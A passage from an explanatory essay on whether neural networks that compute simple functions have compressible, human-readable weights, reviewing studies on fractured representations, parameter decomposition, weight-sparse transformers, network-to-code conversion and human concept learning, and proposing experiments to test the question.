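
Kumar and colleagues first rewrote each of these networks as an equivalent ordinary layered network. They then trained the same layout from random weights for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture at 256 by 256 pixels. The new picture looked identical to the original. Because the layout can represent the evolved network, training could in principle have ended at the same tidy weights.

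The trained network ended up very different from the evolved one. Each unit's activity over all the pixels can be drawn as a picture, showing what the unit does. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units handle the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patches and fine stripes.

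Changing one weight at a time showed the same contrast. In the evolved skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, changing any one weight distorts the picture in ways that don't match any feature of a skull. In the trained apple, some weights change the apple's size, but they also change the stem. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples in the paper to show both kinds of network at their best, and published the complete set.

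They say the trained networks have a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the similarity between the two sides, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. The evolved networks come close to the opposite, a *unified factored representation*.

The trained network might be just as orderly in the right coordinates, as the network that multiplies modulo 113 turned out to be. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its main directions of variation, but the patterns became only slightly more regular. They also changed the weights along random directions, a test that gives the same kind of result however a layer is rotated. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still broke apart. Ordinary ReLU networks trained on the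 three pictures had disorderly units too. These checks make a hidden order less likely, but they cover only linear changes of coordinates.

### What one picture can show

The skull experiment shows that training can find a messy solution even when the network's layout allows a tidy one. It doesn't show how often this happens in networks that learn from varied data.

A network that draws a single picture has no unseen inputs to handle, because training covers every possible input. Learning the picture's symmetry wouldn't reduce its error if it can fit both sides separately. The published training recipe also mentions only the error in the pixel colours, with no weight decay. In modular arithmetic, networks trained without regularisation stayed complex too, so the complex weights may result from the lack of any pressure towards simple ones rather than from gradient descent itself. Kumar and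 colleagues acknowledge that regularisation or a different layout might help.

The evolved networks had several advantages over the trained ones. People like symmetrical pictures and tend to select them, and a skull network bred from a symmetrical ancestor inherits the units that make its picture symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley bred networks automatically towards existing Picbreeder pictures. These networks needed noticeably more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

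The study's main gap on weight complexity is that it judges order by eye and doesn't measure how many bits either network's weights need. A neuron whose pattern looks chaotic may still work with coarsely rounded weights, and an orderly network may need very precise ones. The two functions may also differ in complexity. The pictures look the same to a person, but the trained network's tiny errors in colour, and its colours between the training pixels, could take many bits to describe.

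Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different methods for the same calculation. But a model that gets the sum wrong for animals computes a function with exceptions, which is more complex than plain addition, so this isn't an example of a simple function with complex weights. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly, but correct answers can't show whether it uses one method or several.

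A better example is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, because it learned from many games instead of copying one picture. The rules of the game fit on a page, and the network follows them well. But when researchers analysed how it keeps track of the board, they found many local rules, each for particular squares and situations. Here too, the researchers observed disorder but didn't measure it in bits.

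### Rewarding order

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the fracture hypothesis in causal terms. Two networks can look identical to an observer and still respond differently when somebody intervenes on their parts. Ordinary training only compares outputs with targets, so it doesn't directly favor orderly parts. A natural next step is to change training so that it does.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the skull study, did this with a second network. This network compresses each hidden unit's pattern to two numbers and tries to reconstruct the pattern from them, which works better for regular patterns than for irregular ones. The main network is trained both to draw the picture correctly and to have patterns that the second network can reconstruct. To keep the second network from adapting to irregular patterns,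 the researchers update it only on the quarter of the pixels that it already reconstructs best.

With this added pressure, gradient descent produced almost the same butterfly, but with visibly more regular units. The disorder in the original experiment is therefore not an unavoidable result of gradient descent or the layout.

Sheppard and colleagues then tried the idea on a two-layer transformer that learns division modulo 97. With ordinary weight decay, a typical run needed about 79,000 steps to get at least 99% of new examples right. Adding the second network cut the median number of steps over eight random starts by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, it cut the number by a factor of more than 100 compared with no regularisation. These figures count only the main network's steps, not the extra computation needed to train the second network.

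The faster learning suggests that orderly internals help a network find a general rule, though *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* found no such benefit from forcing matrices to use few directions. The tasks and networks differ, which may explain the contrast, but it's also possible that only some kinds of simplicity help. Neither result supports the hopeful argument's assumption, which is about ordinary training. If networks become orderly only when training includes a special penalty for disorder, a simple function isn't enough to give them orderly weights.

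### An experiment that would settle the step

A decisive experiment would measure function complexity and weight complexity in the same trained networks, over many functions. Researchers could write several hundred short programs of different lengths, each with few enough possible inputs to test every one, and add some functions with random outputs for contrast. For every function, they would train networks with the same architecture and standard training settings, including weight decay, from many random initializations. They would keep only the networks that give the right answer on every input, so that all networks for one program compute the same function.

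The next step would be to compress each network without using its training script or seed, while keeping its answers the same. If simple functions come with simple weights, networks for short programs should compress much further than networks for long programs or random tables. If all the networks compress to about the same size, that assumption is wrong for that training recipe. Networks compiled from the same programs would be a useful comparison.

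Kumar and colleagues propose a related test in which a network learns to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and so on, with an input number that selects which skull to draw. With enough skulls, learning symmetry once might take fewer weights than learning each side of every skull. If the network's compressed size grew more slowly than the number of skulls, and single weights began to control the same feature in all of them, the network would be reusing what it had learned across skulls. If it only added more patches, more data would not have solved the problem.

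A smaller test could start now, because the code and the Picbreeder data for the three original pictures are public. Researchers could compress the evolved and trained skull networks to the same pixel error and compare their sizes. If the trained network shrank to the size of the evolved one, most of its apparent disorder would be detail that the picture doesn't need. If it stayed much larger, the compressor might have missed its structure. To find out how likely that is, they could disguise the evolved network by reordering its units and adding surplus ones, then check whether the same compressor still recovers its small size.

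## Whether compressible weights are easier for people to understand

Even if a trained network's weights compress well, the hopeful argument holds only if people can turn the compressed form into an account they can follow. The scrambled password check shows that they can't always do this, but for trained networks, whether they can may depend largely on the kind of compression. Coarse rounding, for example, did not make modular addition networks easier to interpret. Researchers who want to understand networks have therefore looked for other kinds of short description.

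### Splitting the weights into parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a method called adversarial parameter decomposition to split the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple parts. They wanted a short list of these parts to account for what the model does at each word, or piece of a word, in a text.

The first step writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each determined by two lists of numbers. A rank-one matrix outputs its second list multiplied by a number that reflects how well the incoming activations match its first list. With the lists (1, 2) and (3, 1), for example, the activations (5, 1) give a match of 1×5 + 2×1 = 7, so the output is 7 × (3, 1) = (21, 7). A full 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while a rank-one matrix of the same shape needs only 1,536 numbers. For each weight matrix,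 one extra part holds whatever the others leave out, so the sum exactly equals the original.

Next, a second network uses the model's activations to assign each part an importance between 0 and 1 at each position. Training penalises the total importance, so that few parts count as necessary on any one input. It also penalises parts that are important at many positions, which encourages the method to separate parts that do unrelated jobs.

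The last step tests whether the unimportant parts really are unimportant. Switching them all off is too lenient a test, because someone could invent a separate part for every training example that gives the right output by itself, then add one more part so that they all sum to the model's weights. Each invented part would pass the test with the others off, although together they would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the model's predictions to stay the same when the unimportant parts are on, off or partly on in any combination. Nobody can try every combination, so the method tries random ones and also searches for the worst one by repeatedly adjusting the strengths of the unimportant parts to change the predictions as much as possible. It then adjusts the parts and their importances so that these combinations change the predictions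 less.

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices that the method splits into parts. The method ended up using 9,972 parts, and the model needs an average of 205 of them (2%) at each position. When the method was allowed more parts, it didn't use more. Older methods that describe activations instead of weights used almost all the parts they were allowed, often by dividing one general part into several narrow ones. The steady number suggests that the new parts reflect the model rather than the method's settings.

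With only the important parts switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the short list misses a good deal of what the model learned later. The worst-case test is harder still. It measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, with zero meaning no change:

| Steps in the search for the worst combination | Change in the predictions |
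|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A change of 0.83 means, roughly, that the altered model gives less than half as much probability to the words the original model expected. At 40.2, almost nothing remains of the original predictions. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every attack, because a thorough search can also exploit meaningless noise in parts the model isn't really using. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they expect that much more is achievable.

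One prediction shows why the strict test matters. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Under the lenient test, 14 parts are enough to predict the bracket, but they fail completely once the search can switch other parts on. The model also predicts the bracket right after "u", less confidently, and that prediction needs 162 parts under the strict test. Anyone looking for the shortest explanation would choose the 14 parts, which identify some of the main pathways but leave out most of what the model does.

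The method also doesn't make the weights as a whole any shorter. Each part takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so all 9,972 parts take between 15 million and 38 million, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. At each position, however, the 205 parts in use amount to less than a million numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, and acknowledge that the length of the description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy measure". A list of 205 parts doesn't explain how they combine. Their diagrams show how strongly one part influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone.

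Many of the parts have an obvious role. One is important for the word "it", and another for "and", "or" and "but". To test this more widely, the researchers gave a language model several texts in which a part was important and one in which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It did about as well as it did with parts found by the best older methods. The researchers also edited a part by hand so that the model containing it completed emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

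### Forcing most weights to zero

The sparse models that Leo Gao cited as a sign of progress are instead trained to have weights that are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained these language models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a concept can't easily spread across many neurons.

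They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

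Understanding another circuit allowed the researchers to predict an error. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give 0.2, but among 100 they give only 0.02, which may be too low for the model to detect that one list is inside another. The researchers therefore expected the model to leave out a bracket at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Long nested lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

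Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each was a small part of its model. They describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

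These models' weights may not take fewer bits than those of an equally capable ordinary model. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, storing each nonzero weight takes about 27 bits, 16 for its value and 11 for its place in the matrix. The computation needed to run a model grows roughly with its total number of weights, including zeros. If an equally capable ordinary model needs 100 to 1,000 times less computation, it should have one to ten weights for every nonzero weight in the sparse model, and these would take 16 to 160 bits. By this rough estimate, the sparse model could take between a sixth and 1.7 times as many bits as the ordinary one. Its circuits may be easier to read mainly because of how the weights are arranged.

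### One weight at a time

A circuit explains one task, but the same weights may do something else in other texts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single nonzero weight has a short description that holds for all the text a model normally processes. They set the weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to pick out such places. For one weight, these places were near words such as "called" and "shouted".

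A good function has to pass two tests. Restoring the weight only where the function applies must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the function doesn't apply must undo at most 25%. The function also can't apply to more than half of all positions. The tests were then repeated on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
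|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same layout. Sparsity clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description of this kind. The gap between the two columns is just as important, because short descriptions that fit the examples at hand are easy to write, but for ordinary models nearly all of them fail on new text. The descriptions that do work on new text cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and the study didn't test whether people could use them.

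### Turning a network into code

For some small networks, software can produce the whole explanation. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented a system called MIPS that converts recurrent networks, the kind with a memory that ARC studied, into Python programs. It works in four steps:

1. Search through many network designs for the simplest one that learns the task perfectly.
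2. Remove redundancy from the trained network.
3. Group the memory's values into clusters, label the clusters with whole numbers, and make a table of which cluster follows from each combination of cluster and input.
4. Look for a short formula that reproduces the table, and write it as code.

Suppose a network tracks whether it has read an odd number of 1s. Its memory should fall into two clusters, 0 for even and 1 for odd. The table then has four rows, and a single operation reproduces all of them: the new state is 1 exactly when the old state and the input differ.

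MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs from descriptions of the tasks, solved 30, including 11 that MIPS could not, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. For about half the tasks, then, a network with a simple function led to a short program. MIPS produced no correct program for the other 30, although it had first searched for the simplest network it could find.

The method relies on the memory forming clusters, which happens when the inputs are separate symbols. The 432-weight network that ARC could not fully explain reads numbers that vary continuously, so it lacks this cause of clustering. When MIPS was published, extending it to large transformers was still a major challenge. The more recent work on sparse models also produces code automatically, but for one weight at a time instead of a whole network.

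### Short rules and human learners

The readers in these studies were the researchers or a language model. Psychologists have tested more directly whether people find things with short descriptions easier to learn. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman showed people drawings of amoebas that differed in up to four features, such as the size and shading of the nucleus. A hidden rule determined which ones belonged to a species. Participants saw all the amoebas, already grouped into members and non-members, for 10 to 20 seconds, and then classified them one by one.

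Feldman measured each rule by the length of the shortest formula that expresses it with AND, OR and NOT, counting every mention of a feature. "The nucleus is large" has length 1, and "large and dark, or small and light" has length 4. The experiments covered 41 kinds of rule and 215 participants, each of whom saw rules from only one of six families. People made more mistakes on rules with longer formulas and fewer when the objects that fit the rule were the smaller group. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

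The length of a formula depends on the language, however. The hardest kind of rule with three features is parity, where an amoeba belongs if an even number of its features have a particular value. Its formula has length 10, but in a language with a symbol for "exactly one of these two", it would mention each feature only once. People evidently found parity hard even though a short English phrase describes it. Feldman's result therefore supports a link between difficulty and description length in one particular language, which happens to suit people.

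Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond such simple yes/no rules. The result doesn't hold for every way of learning those rules either. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, review studies that found a different order of difficulty. When adults sort colours by brightness, hue and saturation, which are hard to tell apart, a rule of length 4, of the form "large and dark, or small and light", becomes harder than rules of length 6. Children and monkeys also find it harder.

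Pape and colleagues explain this by how uncertain a learner remains after seeing some of the features. For the rule of length 4, neither size nor shading alone gives any information, but together they determine the answer. A learner who can pick out this pair finds the rule easy, while one who can't gets little help from most combinations of features. The rule's difficulty can therefore vary between learners even though its shortest formula stays the same.

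*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports broadly similar results for harder puzzles. It tested 40 people in a supervised experiment and 220 online. Performance was closely related to the complexity of the rule, and people thought for longer about harder problems. People who were wrong often gave the same wrong answer, so their mistakes were not just random.

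### Which kind of length slows readers down

Learning a rule from examples is different from using an explanation someone else wrote. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people short lists of rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens. They used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the recommendation.

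The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept between 52 and 70 in each, mostly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. They measured how much time different kinds of complexity added to correct answers:

| Change to the explanation | Effect on time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | about 1 second more |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | about 2 seconds more |
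| One more new concept | about 6 seconds more |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | no significant effect |
| Naming a concept separately instead of writing it out each time | 8 to 13 seconds more |

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed. People took longer and made more mistakes when asked what would happen after a change than when asked for a straightforward prediction.

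The results for repetition and naming suggest that compression may not help readers. A compressor saves space by defining a repeated pattern once and referring back to it. In these experiments, repetition made the task only a little harder for readers, while having to look up a definition made it much harder. But each named concept appeared only twice, and every question came with a new set of rules. A concept that explains thousands of a network's decisions could well be worth learning, as the circles were for modular addition.

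### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A simple explanation may help people with one task but not with another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first two experiments, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions of the model made the same predictions, so only the presentation varied.

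People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who were given an eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although they would have done better if they had. People who saw the formula with all eight features were worst at both guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices.

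The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that, in three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The exception was the experiment where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. A warning that the apartment was unusual also removed the difference, which suggests that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

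Yet the researchers had used the same formula to design the apartment. They could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, just as Gao and colleagues could see that a long list would cause their model to make errors. A readable model helped people who had time to study it for weaknesses, but hindered those who only wanted a price.

Other studies confirm that the choice of task matters. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affects whether people can tell which model is more accurate. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for clinical decisions, people took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with the most complex kind. They spent no more time on cases where the explanation was wrong, so they probably didn't use the extra time to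 check it.

People can also predict a system without understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to learn how a simulated AI classified curves by the peaks and troughs in one region. More of them could state the rule when given fully correct explanations than when given degraded ones. But some who predicted the AI's decisions accurately still described the rule wrongly.

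### From ten rules to ten thousand parts

These experiments can show that "shorter is easier" isn't a general law, because one clear small-scale exception is enough. They also suggest which kinds of complexity to penalize when software searches for an explanation, but they can't show how hard a large network is to understand.

If each new concept took six seconds, a reader could get through the 9,972 parts of the decomposed language model in 17 hours. But the parts affect one another. Ten rules form 45 pairs, while 9,972 parts form about 50 million, and a reader can't know in advance which pairs matter. An experiment with ten lines and five new concepts can't measure that difficulty.

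The participants also received an explanation that was already complete, correct and written in familiar words, whereas someone has to find the explanation of a network first. At a day per circuit, Gao and colleagues spent more than half an hour on each node of the circuit for quotation marks, including removing surplus nodes and checking what the others did. Most of the effort of understanding a network may come before an ordinary reader has an explanation to read.

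The people tested also differ from the people who would use the explanations. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compared two styles of explanation, tested 340 people after excluding another 300 who had failed a simple comprehension check. Some of those excluded may have been in a hurry, but many might not have understood the task, so the results may overestimate how much an explanation would help a loan applicant. The results may also underestimate what people who study networks for a living can understand, because they have training, software and weeks of time, while the participants did a few minutes of online work.

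### Networks with equal bits and different forms

A better experiment would test experienced readers on real networks and vary the number of bits separately from the form of the weights. Researchers could train two kinds of network on the same tasks to the same loss, one with a few precise weights and zeros everywhere else, and the other with many coarsely rounded weights. They could adjust the number of nonzero weights and the amount of rounding until both kinds compress to the same size. They would also need a version of each kind that does the tasks equally well but takes several times as many bits.

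Each reader would get one network, a fixed amount of time and the same tools. A control group could run the networks but not look inside them. Everyone would answer the same questions about how the network will respond to certain rare inputs, what will happen if someone switches off a particular neuron, and whether the network contains an exception that the researchers planted. Readers should also have to state the rule behind their predictions, because people can predict well with the wrong rule.

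If readers did better with smaller networks, whether sparse or rounded, and equally well with sparse and rounded networks of the same size, that would be good evidence that compressibility itself makes weights easier to understand. If they did much better with the sparse network than with the rounded one of the same size, the number of bits would be a poor guide to how understandable the weights are, and the form of the weights would matter more. If they did no better than the control group, they would have learned nothing from looking at the weights that they could not have learned by testing the network.

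The hopeful argument is about ordinary training, which doesn't force weights to zero or round them. The researchers should therefore add networks trained in the ordinary way, with different random starts and amounts of weight decay, and check whether those that compress further are easier to read. With ten tasks, four networks, and five readers and five controls for each combination, the main experiment would take 400 days of work at one day per person per task. Gao and colleagues have already published some of the material, namely their sparse models and the circuits they found in them.
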